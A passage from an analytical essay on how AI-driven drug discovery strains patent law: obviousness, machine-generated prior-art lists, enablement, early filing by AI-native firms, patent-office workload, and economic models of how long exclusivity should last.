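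Courts could move first, and IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) advises applicants to write patents that will survive in court, where the rules are stricter than the patent office's. Ni reads *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025) as the Federal Circuit explicitly endorsing the idea of a skilled person with access to machine learning. The patents were on detecting irregular heartbeats with a wearable device, and some of the claims covered machine learning. The court accepted that a skilled person would have known to use it. It did not ask what a machine would have invented, so the ruling supports only Abbott's first premise.

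A challenger also has to prove that the patented invention was obvious. In November 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld decisions that Google had not proved three patents on hand-held virtual reality viewers obvious (Esfandiari 2026, *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Findings That Google Failed to Prove VR Viewer*). A generic manufacturer that relied on AI would have to prove which model was ordinary, what that model would have produced, and why a chemist would have chosen that output, all as of a date many years earlier.

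### Experiments with models as judges

Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, gave several language models parts of the qualifying exam for European patent attorneys. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 82% of its answers correct. The smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama, got 50% to 55%, little better than guessing on true-or-false questions. Patent experts who read the models' explanations were more critical than the scores suggest, and considered the failure to grasp and apply novelty and obviousness serious. Claude Opus, for example, explained some rules perfectly but missed that different claims in one application can face different prior art. Khera and colleagues suggest that models may confuse the legal meanings of words like "novelty" and "obviousness" with their everyday ones.

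*Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025) tested the simpler question of whether an earlier document already discloses an invention. A large Llama model outperformed the human benchmark when given a few examples and asked to explain its reasoning before answering. It was especially reliable when it concluded that an invention was not new. *PANORAMA* (2025) also covers obviousness. It turns records of real patent examinations into three tasks: finding the relevant prior art, identifying the key paragraphs, and deciding whether the claim is new and non-obvious.

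The models in these studies are now well behind the best ones, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what a current system would get wrong. All three studies also test models as examiners or attorneys, which is a more lasting problem. A model that agrees with examiners has learned how they rule, including their errors and their hindsight bias, since examiners also see the invention before they judge it.

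Testing a model as the skilled person would require a different experiment. Researchers would freeze a model before a set of filing dates, give it only the problems that people in each field were then working on, and record how often it arrived at the claimed inventions within an ordinary budget. The sample would need to include both patents that courts had upheld and patents they had struck down. If the model reproduced the inventions in both groups equally often, reproducibility would not match what judges now mean by obvious. If it mostly reproduced those in the struck-down patents, Abbott's test could be introduced without much disruption, at least until the next generation of models.

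## Patents and publications on molecules that nobody has tested

A molecule that was not obvious can still be unpatentable if somebody has already published its structure. In the version of the example where a standard model produced molecule M only once in a million outputs, M was probably not obvious. But if a rival had run that model 30 million times and posted every structure online, the list would almost certainly include M, and the company could probably no longer claim it as new. The list would take up about 1.5 gigabytes as plain text, less than many films.

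People can use software to disclose molecules far faster than anyone can test them. Companies can also use it to file patent applications on molecules they know little about. These practices overlap because a published patent application remains prior art even if the company abandons it.

### When a published structure blocks a patent

An earlier publication, like the student's thesis, can defeat a claim to a molecule even if nobody had made the molecule or knew of a use for it, provided that a skilled chemist could have made it. The Duke University law professor Arti Rai (2025), in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, points out that including the structure in a "laundry list" can be enough to defeat the claim. In 1990 the US patent office's appeal board rejected a claim to a compound that an earlier document had named along with 45 others. The board compared the document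 to the Merck Index, a chemical reference book that, it reasoned, describes each of its 10,000 compounds.

A patent or paper that describes a broad class of molecules usually does not disclose each member. Chemists often describe a class with a single drawing, called a Markush formula, in which several positions can each hold any fragment from a list. With four positions and 50 options for each, one drawing covers 6.25 million molecules. US courts treat the drawing as disclosing every member only if the class is so small that a chemist would at once picture each one. In *In re Petering* (1962), a class of 20 was small enough. A larger class may still help to show that a member was obvious, but only if the chemist had a reason to choose it.

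The law therefore treats a drawing that covers 6.25 million molecules very differently from a file that lists them, although a chemist can't learn from either which ones are worth making. The distinction made sense when people had to write out each structure, because they mostly listed compounds that interested them. A program can now turn the drawing into the list in minutes.

Before filing for a patent, a company can search existing patents for its molecule. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* describes how to compare generated structures with SureChEMBL, a database of structures extracted from the text and images of patents. A molecule missing from the database may still fall within a broad class that somebody else has patented. The molecule could be new and patentable, but the company would need the other patent owner's permission to sell it. A laboratory can also lose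 the chance to patent its molecules in Europe by publishing its model's output, because European law generally requires inventors to file before they publish. US law gives them a year to file afterward.

### Whether a chemist could have made it

Under *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* (2024), a chapter of the patent office's manual for examiners, an examiner may reject a claim over an earlier publication without checking whether the publication enables anyone to make the molecule. An applicant who argues that nobody could have made the molecule from a bare structure then has to prove it.

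An applicant can overcome an earlier publication of a compound with evidence that the known methods of making it don't work. In one case, it was enough that chemists had tried those methods and failed. An expert's reasoned statement that the known method would not work can also succeed, and the applicant does not have to rule out every conceivable method. In another case, the applicant showed that the earlier researchers had never made the compound, but the court thought this irrelevant because older patents described how to make compounds of that kind. Showing that the earlier researchers had no proof the compound was effective doesn't help either.

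These rules are a problem for a drug company whose candidate appears in a machine-made list. The company has made the molecule, usually by ordinary chemistry, and its own application explains how, so it can hardly argue that a skilled chemist couldn't have done the same unless it had to invent a new synthesis. Generative models produce many structures that nobody can make, but companies do not try to patent those. As software gets better at planning syntheses, even fewer applicants will be able to rebut the presumption.

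Agilent Technologies lost patents on chemically modified guide RNAs, the molecules that steer the gene-editing tool CRISPR, over an abandoned patent application that included prophetic examples, which describe experiments nobody has carried out. The Federal Circuit ruled against Agilent in June 2025, and White & Case's *Federal Circuit reinforces standard for prior art enablement in CRISPR dispute* notes that challenges like Agilent's have rarely succeeded in recent years. Patently-O's *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement* (2025) quotes Agilent's petition to the Supreme Court, which asked whether the Court should discard or narrow the rule that a publication needs no proof of efficacy to count as prior art. Agilent (2026) also urged the justices not to wait for a case "directly involving AI". The Court declined to hear the appeal on 30 March 2026, as Kass (2026) reported in *High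 Court Turns Away CRISPR Patent Validity Dispute*.

The law professor Dennis Crouch thinks the presumption of enablement is no longer justified. Crouch (2025) argues in *Should Abandoned Applications Be Presumed Enabling?* that publication used to involve some gatekeeping, so a printed document probably reflected real knowledge. Patent offices now publish applications regardless of technical merit, preprint servers host unreviewed papers, and AI produces large amounts of text that reflects little real knowledge.

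Crouch's criticism applies better to descriptions of how something works than to chemical structures. A model can write a convincing account of a gene therapy that would fail, and a reader who followed it would waste months. A chemist can often make an ordinary small molecule from its structure, so the presumption is often true for such molecules.

### Publishing ideas in bulk

In 2016 the artist and engineer Alexander Reben started All Prior Art, which uses software to recombine phrases from existing patents and publishes the results so that nobody can patent them. Most of the output is close to nonsense. *AI-Generated Inventions* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2023) mentions the project and treats whether disclosures by AI would be enabling as the key question. Reben's texts would mostly fail that test, but a list of small molecules from a good chemical model would often pass.

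The review *Computer-aided drug discovery* reports that some companies already publish discoveries to stop competitors from patenting them. In the 1990s the drug company Merck paid for university researchers to put human gene fragments into a public database, partly so that rivals could not own them. De Rassenfosse and his colleagues expect that firms may flood a field with prior art to keep it open for themselves, which could create patent-free zones with unknown effects on product development.

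Nobody could disclose every drug-like molecule. Estimates of their number run from 10³³ to 10⁶⁰, so a trillion random structures would cover at most one in 10²¹ of them. Covering the molecules that might bind to a single protein is much easier, because a model given the shape of the protein's pocket can concentrate its output on them. A company that already sells a drug for that protein would have the clearest motive to do this. A generic manufacturer would have much less motive, since it needs somebody else to pay for the trials before it has anything to copy.

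Rai would count a disclosure as prior art only if it identified a specific, scientifically plausible use for the molecule. The rule would apply equally to people and machines, which is sensible because examiners often cannot tell who or what wrote a document, and anyone who wanted machine output to count could put a person's name on it. The drawback is that if a chemist made and published a new compound but knew of no use for it, another company could later patent the compound itself, whereas today it could patent only a new use.

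Rai's proposed rule would also be easy to satisfy on paper, because a program that lists 30 million structures can add "blocks TNIK, for lung fibrosis" to every line. The proposal would therefore depend on how examiners judged plausibility, and the best evidence would be how often the program's predictions come true. If one in a million does, chemists learn almost nothing from the list, and it should not block a patent. If nine in ten do, the list is real knowledge, and it is hard to justify letting someone else later patent the molecules on it, even though, as the legal scholar Benjamin Roin argues, companies tend to abandon drugs they cannot patent.

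### Patenting before testing

A company that fears someone else's list can file first, before it has tested much. Janet Freilich of Boston University and Rai looked for signs of this in *What patents on AI-derived drugs reveal*, published in *Science* in 2025. Patents rarely describe how a molecule was found, so Freilich and Rai looked instead for "AI-native" firms, which market themselves as relying exclusively on AI to develop drugs. They found 116, according to Duke Law School's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025).

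Freilich and Rai examined 77 granted compound patents from AI companies. They matched each with a random small-molecule patent that the same law firm had filed within two years of it for a non-AI company in the same size class. The fullest account of their method is in *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?*, a critical response by Rose Hughes on the intellectual property blog IPKat.

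| What the patent contained | AI-native firms | Matched firms |
|---|---|---|
| Any experiments in animals | 23% | 47% |
| Average number of compounds tested in animals | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Share of disclosed compounds tested in animals | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Tests of how the body absorbs, breaks down and tolerates the drug | 12% | 26% |
| A specific formulation | 1% | 14% |

With 77 patents in each group, the 24-point gap in animal testing could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 39 points. The AI-native patents therefore very probably do contain less animal data. (Duke Law School's article describes the 23% and 47% as shares of firms, but the comparison was between patents.)

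Freilich and Rai worry that these patents will discourage other companies from working on the molecules, while the owners struggle to find partners because there is little evidence. Some useful drugs might then never reach patients. They recommend stricter requirements for patentability, and suggest that AI companies disclose their computational methods and results and offer other evidence that a compound is viable when they have no animal data.

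Hughes replies that drug discovery is expensive, so firms have little reason to pursue patents on molecules they don't believe in. A firm that only wanted to block rivals could publish the structures and save the cost of a patent. Patent law has never required animal data, and more than half of the traditional firms' patents had none. Small companies have long filed earlier than large ones, to attract investors. A large company considering a licence will also ask to see the unpublished data. Hughes adds that leaving out data on doses and formulations can be good strategy, because the company can patent those later.

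Hughes is right about the limits of the data. A patent without animal experiments doesn't prove that the company did none, and Freilich and Rai accept that their figures do not show that AI firms file earlier. They also could not tell how much the traditional firms use AI. They were therefore comparing companies that advertise their AI with companies that do not, and the first group may simply have less money for animal studies.

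The argument about incentives is weaker. It shows that firms believe in their molecules when they file, but a firm can still run out of money and leave behind a patent that deters others. Hughes also concedes that small firms use patents to market themselves, which gives them a reason to patent molecules with uncertain prospects. The best check on such patenting is the patent term, which runs from filing. If the developer of the asthma tablet had filed two years earlier and the trials had taken as long, the tablet would have 10.3 years of patent protection after approval instead of 12.3. A large company that expects to sell the drug will care about those two years, but a start-up that needs money this year may not.

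Following these 154 patents for a decade would give better evidence, by showing how many of the molecules reach trials and whether other companies avoid the rest. The patents also predate the spread of language models that can draft applications, so they are little evidence of what firms do now. Freilich and Rai (2026) have since reported in *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs* that patents on such drugs show signs of scientific progress but also raise new legal problems.

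### How much one application can claim

Filing early would be far more profitable if a company could test a few molecules and claim millions. The Supreme Court made that harder in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had developed antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to a protein called PCSK9 and stopping it from destroying the receptors that clear cholesterol from the blood. It claimed every antibody that attached to certain sites on PCSK9 and blocked it, a class that could have contained millions. Amgen gave the sequences of 26 and, for the rest, described ways of making candidates and testing whether they worked.

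The Court unanimously held the claims invalid because Amgen had not enabled the whole class. It considered Amgen's methods little more than "research assignments". The Court relied partly on an 1895 dispute over light bulbs, in which two inventors had made a working filament from carbonised paper and claimed every fibrous or textile material. Most such materials failed, and Thomas Edison's team tried thousands of plants before it found a suitable bamboo. An inventor does not have to describe every member of a class and may leave readers a reasonable amount of testing, but must teach more to support a broader claim.

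This standard does not apply to prior art. Patently-O's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Enablement Standards* (2025) explains that, in Agilent's case, the Federal Circuit held that a publication has to enable only one embodiment of a claim to defeat it. Machine-made lists are therefore most dangerous to broad claims. If a company claims a class of a million molecules and someone has already published one that a chemist could make, the claim fails as written and the company has to narrow it.

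#### Whether better prediction allows broader claims

A patent could also teach less if the skilled person had better tools, and three lawyers at the firm Akin argue in pharmaphorum's *Patentability and predictability in AI-assisted drug discovery* that this may allow broader claims. If one candidate antibody in a thousand works, a reader has to make and test about a thousand to find another, but only about two if half the antibodies designed by standard software work. On this view, a patent like Amgen's might be valid if ordinary researchers had such software on the filing date. Later software could not make an older patent valid, because courts judge enablement as of that date.

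The argument is sound but incomplete, because a high success rate alone doesn't support a claim to a whole class of antibodies. The model would also have to help readers find antibodies throughout the class. If nine out of ten antibodies that a model designs block PCSK9, but all of them closely resemble Amgen's 26 examples, the rest of the class is as hard to find as before. US law also has a written description requirement, under which an applicant must show that the inventors possessed what they claim, usually by describing its structure. A tool that lets readers find the other antibodies doesn't show that the applicant had already found them.

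The same software may also make the claim obvious. An applicant could still get a broad patent if the inventive step was something else, such as discovering which sites on PCSK9 to block, and the software made the rest routine. That would favour companies that discover new biology over those that generate molecules for known targets.

### Rai's reliability standard

Rai thinks patent law requires too little evidence from all applicants, and that AI makes this weakness urgent. The utility requirement excludes little beyond inventions like perpetual motion machines. Rai would require applicants to show that an ordinary scientist in the field would find the invention reliable. They could do so by testing the molecule, explaining the reasoning behind it, disclosing a sound method of discovery, or combining these. Rai wouldn't require clinical trials, because patents are meant to help pay for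 them.

Gene fragments are the precedent for patent applications on untested molecules. In the 1990s companies sequenced small pieces of DNA by machine and filed huge numbers of patent applications on them, often without knowing what the genes did. By one estimate, a single examiner would have needed more than 90 years to review the applications. The US patent office announced in 1999 that it would reject applications that gave no specific and substantial use for a fragment, and the Federal Circuit upheld this approach in 2005.

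Rai found that companies now say almost nothing about their use of AI. In a separate sample of 40 AI-native firms with 135 patents on molecules and other outputs, only four patents mentioned AI. Companies may fear that disclosing their use of AI would help somebody challenge the inventors or argue that the molecule was obvious. Insilico Medicine left its discovery process out of its patent, and IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025) suggests that including it might have strengthened the patent in Europe and supported broader claims. But disclosure could reveal that a company had infringed somebody's patent on an AI tool.

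To overcome this reluctance, Rai proposes a trade. Applicants who explained how people built, checked and refined the AI's work would get a statement in the examiner's record that they had named the right inventors. Courts would treat this statement as a safe harbour against later challenges, and the disclosure would also help to show that the invention wasn't obvious. Rai thinks the two-page account of its software that Insilico later published, together with the laboratory tests in its patent, could satisfy the higher standard without animal studies.

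Small firms could also cite public models, such as those the FDA is developing to predict toxicity. Rai gives the example of a toxicity model that scientists at the drug company AbbVie trained on safety data from more than a million compounds. They tried it on 857 molecules, of which 401 had won approval and 456 had failed in trials, and it correctly predicted more than 70% of the molecules' known unintended effects on other proteins.

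The plan has several difficulties. Examiners have little time, and Rai accepts that a standard with several factors would take longer to apply than the present one. Start-ups often need an early patent to raise money, and research Rai cites suggests that a first patent does help them. The safe harbour also built on the inventorship guidance that the patent office withdrew in 2025, so it has lost its administrative starting point, although Rai always expected that Congress or the courts would have to confirm the change.

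A description of a method is also weak evidence that a particular molecule works, because an applicant could describe its training data carefully and still have a poor model. The model's track record would be more useful. If chemists had made the last 200 molecules it designed for similar proteins, and 60 had blocked their targets, an examiner could give a new prediction roughly a 30% chance of being right. Companies that had never checked their models would have nothing to report and would have to test the molecule instead.

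### What a flood would do to patent offices

The patent office received more than 650,000 applications in fiscal year 2021. By early 2025, more than 800,000 applications were waiting for an examiner's first review. If each of the 116 AI-native firms filed 1,000 extra applications a year, annual filings would rise by about 18% from the 2021 level.

Fees would do little to stop them. A large company pays about $2,000 to file an application and have it examined, so 1,000 applications would cost $2 million, much less than Paul and his colleagues estimated for discovering one candidate. Having attorneys draft an application has usually cost several times more than the fees, but language models are making drafting cheaper.

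AI-drafted applications may also be harder to examine. For Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, the former patent examiner Victoria Fang and the engineer Nicholas Ouellette had two specialised drafting tools and ChatGPT-4o write patent descriptions for four fluid dynamics technologies. The tools explained the two existing technologies well enough for a skilled researcher to reproduce them, though with some errors. For the two hypothetical technologies, they produced credible descriptions that didn't work, and many of these would probably have satisfied an examiner. Today's models are much stronger and would make fewer mistakes, but their wrong descriptions may also be harder to spot.

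Ouellette and her co-authors want inventors to build some version of an invention before they file, or else meet stricter disclosure rules. For a drug, this could mean making the molecule, a requirement that would stop most bulk filing and cost serious companies little. They also suggest consulting outside experts, using AI to flag doubtful applications, and giving challengers more than nine months to dispute a patent's disclosure at the patent office.

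De Rassenfosse and his colleagues think patent offices will have to use AI, but doubt that their tools will match those of the best applicants or that legislators will allow patents to be granted without a human decision. Sharing work with foreign offices has not helped much, since fewer than 6,000 of the 2021 applications used the main scheme for it. They suggest asking applicants who use AI to search the prior art themselves, which should take little extra work because their software has probably already processed most of it, though applicants have an obvious incentive not to search thoroughly.

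Their most radical suggestion is to examine the machine instead of each invention. A patent office would certify a system that reliably produced new and non-obvious inventions, then presume that its later outputs deserved patents, with occasional spot checks. In return, the patents might have a shorter term, or the owner might have to license them on fair terms, though international treaties require a term of at least 20 years. Certification would work for non-obviousness only until ordinary researchers had the same system. Novelty would be a problem from the start, because a machine can produce a molecule that somebody else published the week before.

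## Whether cheaper and faster invention justifies shorter exclusivity

Giving certified machines shorter patents would be worthwhile only if those patents still repaid the people who bring inventions to market. Legislators have rarely tried to calculate how long a patent must last to do that. Bertolotti (2022), in *Patent Length, Innovation, and the Role of Technology Disclosure Externalities*, notes that the first American term, 14 years from grant, copied an English rule based on the time it took to train two sets of apprentices. The 17-year term that replaced it in 1861 was a political compromise, and today's 20-year term came from an international trade agreement.

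### Nordhaus's trade-off

The economist William Nordhaus worked out the basic trade-off in 1969. Longer exclusivity makes more inventions worth pursuing, but it also prolongs high prices on inventions that companies would have produced anyway. High prices move money from buyers to the company and stop some people from buying. Suppose a pill costs $5 to make and sells for $100 while the patent lasts. Someone who would pay $60 goes without it, even though that is well above the cost of making it. Economists call the value lost through these missed sales deadweight loss, and it continues until copies arrive.

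In *Patents and Research Investments* (2016), Budish, Roin and Williams restate the model as a choice between projects. A company pursues a project if it costs no more than the chance of success times the yearly profit times the years of monopoly. With a 20% chance of success, $100 million a year and 12 years of monopoly, the company would spend up to $240 million. The monopoly ends when the patent expires or the product becomes obsolete, whichever comes first. If something better would replace the product after five years, the company would spend at most $100 million, even if the patent lasts longer.

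Whether to add a year of exclusivity depends on how companies would respond. Suppose they bring out 50 products a year regardless, and another year of monopoly on each costs society $100 million in missed sales. The extra year then costs $5 billion for each year's products. It is worthwhile if it also induces two more products, each worth $4 billion to society after development costs, but not if it induces only one. The best length is the one at which another year would do as much harm as good.

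In this model, society should grant less exclusivity when more inventions would appear without it. Cheaper invention probably increases the number that would, which is the general argument for shortening exclusivity. Exclusivity should be longer in the model where research responds strongly to it and where the additional inventions are especially valuable.

### The break-even length

A simple formula gives the length of exclusivity one product needs to recover its cost. Let π be the yearly profit before copies arrive, r the interest rate, and K the cost of developing the product, including failures and the cost of capital, valued at launch. Assume the profit is steady and falls to zero when copies arrive.

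1. A dollar earned t years after launch is worth e^(−rt) dollars at launch. At 10% interest, a dollar earned after seven years is worth about 50 cents.
2. Adding up the profits over T years of exclusivity gives (π/r)·(1 − e^(−rT)).
3. The company breaks even when this sum equals K, so T = −(1/r)·ln(1 − rK/π).

A hypothetical product that costs $1.5 billion to develop and earns $300 million a year needs 6.9 years of exclusivity to recover its cost at 10% interest. If discovery makes up a third of the cost and becomes 90% cheaper, the total cost, K, falls to $1.05 billion and the product needs 4.3 years. If the whole cost falls by 90%, it needs only half a year. If K were more than $3 billion (π/r), no period would be long enough.

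A shorter break-even length doesn't by itself justify shorter exclusivity, because society can use the savings in two ways. If discovery becomes cheaper and exclusivity stays at 6.9 years, a product needs to earn only $210 million a year, instead of $300 million, to be worth developing, so companies will develop more products. If lawmakers cut exclusivity to 4.3 years, companies will develop the same products as before, but buyers will get copies 2.6 years sooner. The better choice depends on how many useful products would earn between $210 million and $300 million a year, which nobody knows in advance.

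The formula also assumes that the first company earns nothing once copies arrive. *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection* (Scherer, 2014) criticises Nordhaus's theory for virtually ignoring the advantages of being first, such as an established name and loyal customers. If the company in the example went on earning $30 million a year after copies arrived, it would need 5.9 years of exclusivity instead of 6.9. Slow early sales have the opposite effect. A product that earned nothing in its first year and $300 million a year after that would need nine years.

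Companies also have to decide whether to invest before they know what a product will earn, and the same patent term applies to products with very different costs and profits. A term just long enough to repay the investment in an average product is too short for many others. Finally, the formula gives the shortest period that would repay a company, but it leaves out buyers, so that period is not necessarily the best one for society.

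### Why grant patents on what a machine invents for free

In *AI-Generated Inventions*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman imagine a machine that invents on its own at no cost, and ask whether the usual reasons for patents would still apply. Those reasons are to encourage people to invent, to persuade companies to bring inventions to market, and to help inventions pass to whoever can use them best.

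#### Encouraging invention

Encouraging invention is the weakest justification for patents when a machine does the inventing, because the machine doesn't need encouragement and each invention costs almost nothing. People would also invent some things out of curiosity, without patents. But somebody has to build the machine, and the article finds no clear answer to whether a patent on the machine would be enough incentive or whether its owner would also need patents on its inventions. That depends on what the machine costs and how much the owner can earn from unpatented inventions.

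De Rassenfosse and his co-authors reject the comparison between patenting a machine's inventions and patenting each screw from a patented screw machine, which would reward the inventor twice. A rival can't copy a screw without making one, they argue, whereas anybody can use an idea. They suggest treating the machine and everything it finds as a single "mega invention" with a large initial cost and a small cost for each result. If each result can get a patent, a more productive machine earns a larger reward. That is better than rewarding every machine equally, but the reward grows with the number of results, regardless of what the machine cost.

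#### Bringing inventions to market

Patents on a machine's inventions are easier to justify when the inventions still need expensive development. Until 1980 the US government kept ownership of most inventions from research it funded, and gave only non-exclusive licences. A company that paid to develop an invention could not stop a competitor from getting the same licence. According to a government report, agencies had licensed fewer than 5% of their 28,000 patents, whereas companies had licensed 25–30% of the patents they were allowed to keep.

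The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allowed universities and other research organisations to patent inventions made with US federal funding and license them exclusively. University patenting and licensing revenues then rose, and several European countries, including Germany and Italy, passed similar laws. *AI-Generated Inventions* treats a public laboratory before 1980 as a good model of an invention machine, because it produced ideas that companies got very cheaply and often left unused.

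This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Companies had the most reason to keep the inventions they already expected to sell, so the two groups of patents were probably very different from the start. Higher licensing revenue doesn't prove that people used more inventions, since universities may have started charging for inventions that companies would otherwise have used for free. The comparison does support the narrower point that a company is reluctant to pay for development if its competitors can use the results.

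If an invention costs nothing to bring to market, this problem disappears. Competing companies would all adopt it at once and buyers would get the whole benefit. The remaining worry is that, without a patent, the owner of the machine might keep the invention secret.

#### Passing inventions on

An unpatented idea is hard to sell because a buyer wants to see it before paying, and has no reason to pay after seeing it. A patent lets the inventor show the idea safely. Publication also lets buyers find inventors instead of waiting to be approached. *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* (Williams, 2017) reports that in biomedicine, after the US began publishing most applications at 18 months, companies became 20% less likely to license a patent after it was granted and significantly more likely to license the invention between publication and grant.

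Only about 12–16% of US patents change hands during their lives, so the benefit of patents in transferring inventions is limited today. Invention machines could make it larger, because building one takes very different skills from manufacturing and selling products. A company that does both can manage without patents for this purpose. De Rassenfosse and his co-authors conclude that the case for patents on machine inventions is "uneasy" and rests mostly on development and transfer.

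### Windfalls and the cost of the machine

A patent is a windfall if the invention would have appeared without it. In *Patents after the Invention Machine*, de Rassenfosse (2026) argues that such windfalls are the main problem AI poses for patents, and that the debate over machine inventors is a distraction. When candidate inventions are cheap and plentiful, patents may give companies broad rights over inventions that would have appeared anyway. He thinks the law still has to preserve incentives in fields with high development costs, such as medicines.

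The hypothetical product from earlier shows how large a windfall could be. With 12.3 years of exclusivity, the same as the asthma tablet, its profits would be worth $2.12 billion at launch. The company would keep about $620 million after costs of $1.5 billion, or $1.07 billion if discovery became 90% cheaper. None of the $450 million saving would reach buyers while exclusivity lasted, because a monopolist sets its price by what people will pay, regardless of what it has already spent on research.

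The usual objection to shorter exclusivity is that the AI system itself is expensive. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a system that designs molecules. If it yields 100 products, each has to earn back $20 million, and the product that needed 4.3 years of exclusivity now needs 4.4. If it yields only ten, each has to earn back $200 million and needs 5.4 years. The objection is strong for a specialised system that yields a few products and weak for one that yields hundreds. It is weaker still for a general-purpose model that people already pay to use for writing software or answering questions, because its developer would have built it without any patents on molecules.

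In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (WIPO, 2024), Cuntz, Fink and Stamm ask what would happen if AI replaced every human inventor and its inventions could not be patented. If innovation consisted only of having ideas, nothing would be lost, because ideas would be free and need no incentive. But companies also pay for laboratories, equipment, product development and the AI systems themselves. The paper cites a study that found research becoming more capital-intensive where companies adopted deep learning, and reports no sign that companies were cutting research budgets.

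Total research spending doesn't show how much exclusivity companies need, because the break-even length depends on the cost of a successful product. A company may spend more on research when each dollar achieves more, even as the cost of each invention falls.

### If another machine would find the same thing next year

Several people often make the same invention at nearly the same time. A 2011 IPWatchdog article points out that this undermines the classic theory of patents. If the law aims to encourage only inventions that others in the field could not have made, it should deny patents on most of the important ones. Shapiro's *Patent Reform* makes the related economic argument that patent holders' rewards should not exceed their contribution to society, and that excessive rewards raise costs for buyers and discourage other inventors.

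Faster machines make this problem worse. Suppose a product would be worth $1 billion a year to society at a competitive price and $800 million a year under a monopoly. If a rival's machine would otherwise have produced it a year later, and companies would then have competed to sell it, the patent gives society the product one year early, which is worth $800 million. But society then loses $200 million in every later year of exclusivity. It breaks even if exclusivity lasts five years, and with 12.3 years it has a net loss of almost $1.5 billion. If nobody else would have found the product for three years, the same 12.3-year patent would leave society about $500 million better off.

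How long an invention would be delayed without patents depends on how fast the cost of inventing falls. Suppose an invention costs $100 million to make today and, without a patent, would earn its inventor $10 million from a short head start. Somebody will make it without a patent once the cost falls to $10 million. If costs fall by 5% a year, that takes 45 years, and a patent brings the invention forward by decades. If costs halve every year, it takes a little over three years. If forecasts of very fast progress are right about the cost of inventing, they therefore weaken the case for long patents considerably.

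There are two objections to this reasoning. First, the rival may have been searching only because it also hoped for a patent. If nobody could get one, both machines might have been working on something else, and the delay would have been much longer than a year. Second, an invention still has to be developed after it is found. If $50 million of the $100 million goes on testing that gets no cheaper, the total cost never falls to $10 million, and without protection nobody will develop the invention, however many machines find it.

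### Products that become obsolete sooner

Faster invention can also shorten the time each product earns money, because a patent stops rivals from selling copies but not from selling something better.

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model an economy in which AI does a growing share of research tasks. Each innovator earns monopoly profits until the next innovator displaces it. The monopoly's value is its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the replacement rate, which measures how often better products arrive. With yearly profits of $300 million and 10% interest, a monopoly would be worth $3 billion if it never ended, but $1.5 billion if the replacement rate were 10% a year.

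The same idea extends the break-even formula by replacing r with r + h, where h is the replacement rate. The company discounts future profits both because it has to wait for them and because a better product may arrive first. The table uses the earlier example of a product that earns $300 million a year, with interest at 10%.

| Replacement rate | Exclusivity needed if K is $1.5 billion | If discovery is 90% cheaper (K is $1.05 billion) | If everything is 90% cheaper (K is $150 million) |
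|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 years | 4.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 5% a year | 9.2 years | 5.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 10% a year | No period is enough | 6.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 15% a year | No period is enough | 8.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 20% a year | No period is enough | No period is enough | 0.5 years |

Cheaper discovery reduces the exclusivity a product needs, while faster replacement by better products increases it. If AI makes discovery 90% cheaper but also raises the replacement rate from zero to 15%, the product needs more exclusivity than before. Replacement hardly matters when the whole cost of development falls, because the company recovers its costs before a better product is likely to arrive.

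Longer patents, however, do little to offset fast replacement. If products are replaced at a rate of 20% a year, each has about a 9% chance of lasting 12 years, so the later years of a patent are worth little to the company. Those years also do little harm to buyers, who have already switched to the better product. Changing the length of a patent in such a field would therefore matter much less than either side of the debate suggests.

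Bazzichi and colleagues focus more on the kind of research companies choose. In their model, a company can combine similar ideas, which usually works but gives a small improvement, or very different ones, which is riskier but gives a larger one. AI makes it easier to combine very different ideas, so companies at first become more ambitious. Past a certain level of automation, the threat of replacement can outweigh this and push them back towards small improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster, because the small improvements come more often.

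This result depends heavily on the assumption that a bold invention opens up more opportunities for the next researchers than a cautious one does, and so hastens its own replacement. If both opened up equal opportunities, more automation would never make companies in the model less ambitious. The evidence so far comes only from the model and numerical simulations of it, so the effect is possible but has not been measured.

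### Waiting for better tools

Companies that expect faster progress may also invest less now. In the earlier example, a product that costs $1.5 billion and has 12.3 years of exclusivity leaves the company about $620 million. If the company expects discovery to become 90% cheaper next year, it can wait and keep $1.07 billion, worth about $970 million today. It will therefore wait, which delays the product for the people who need it. A company also has reason to hold back if it fears its product may be obsolete soon after launch. Both effects are reasons not to shorten exclusivity, since a smaller reward makes it even less attractive to start now.

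Competition discourages the first kind of delay. If the company thinks a rival has more than about a 36% chance of patenting the product during the year, it does better to start now. Patents help create this pressure because they reward whoever files first. The reduced delay partly offsets the duplicate spending when several companies race to the same result.

Bertolotti found evidence that expectations delay research, although the expectations were about a change in patent law. In 1995 the US changed the patent term from 17 years after grant to 20 years after filing. Fields where the patent office worked quickly gained protection, while those where it worked slowly gained less or lost some. Businesses had known about the change since at least 1992. In the fields that stood to gain, research and patenting fell until the new term took effect, apparently because companies slowed their projects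 to qualify for it.

Research in those fields stayed low for a while even after the change. Bertolotti attributes this to the earlier slowdown, which left companies with fewer published patents to learn from. The estimates also suggest that announcing a better patent term a year before introducing it would reduce economic output by about 1% in the short run. By the same logic, announcing a shorter term in advance might set off a rush to file patents, many of them for inventions that were not yet ready.

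### How research responds to patent length

All of these arguments depend on how much research companies would give up if exclusivity were shorter. After reviewing nearly half a century of work, Budish and colleagues concluded that there was "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on this. The response is hard to measure because that requires counting inventions that companies could have made but didn't.

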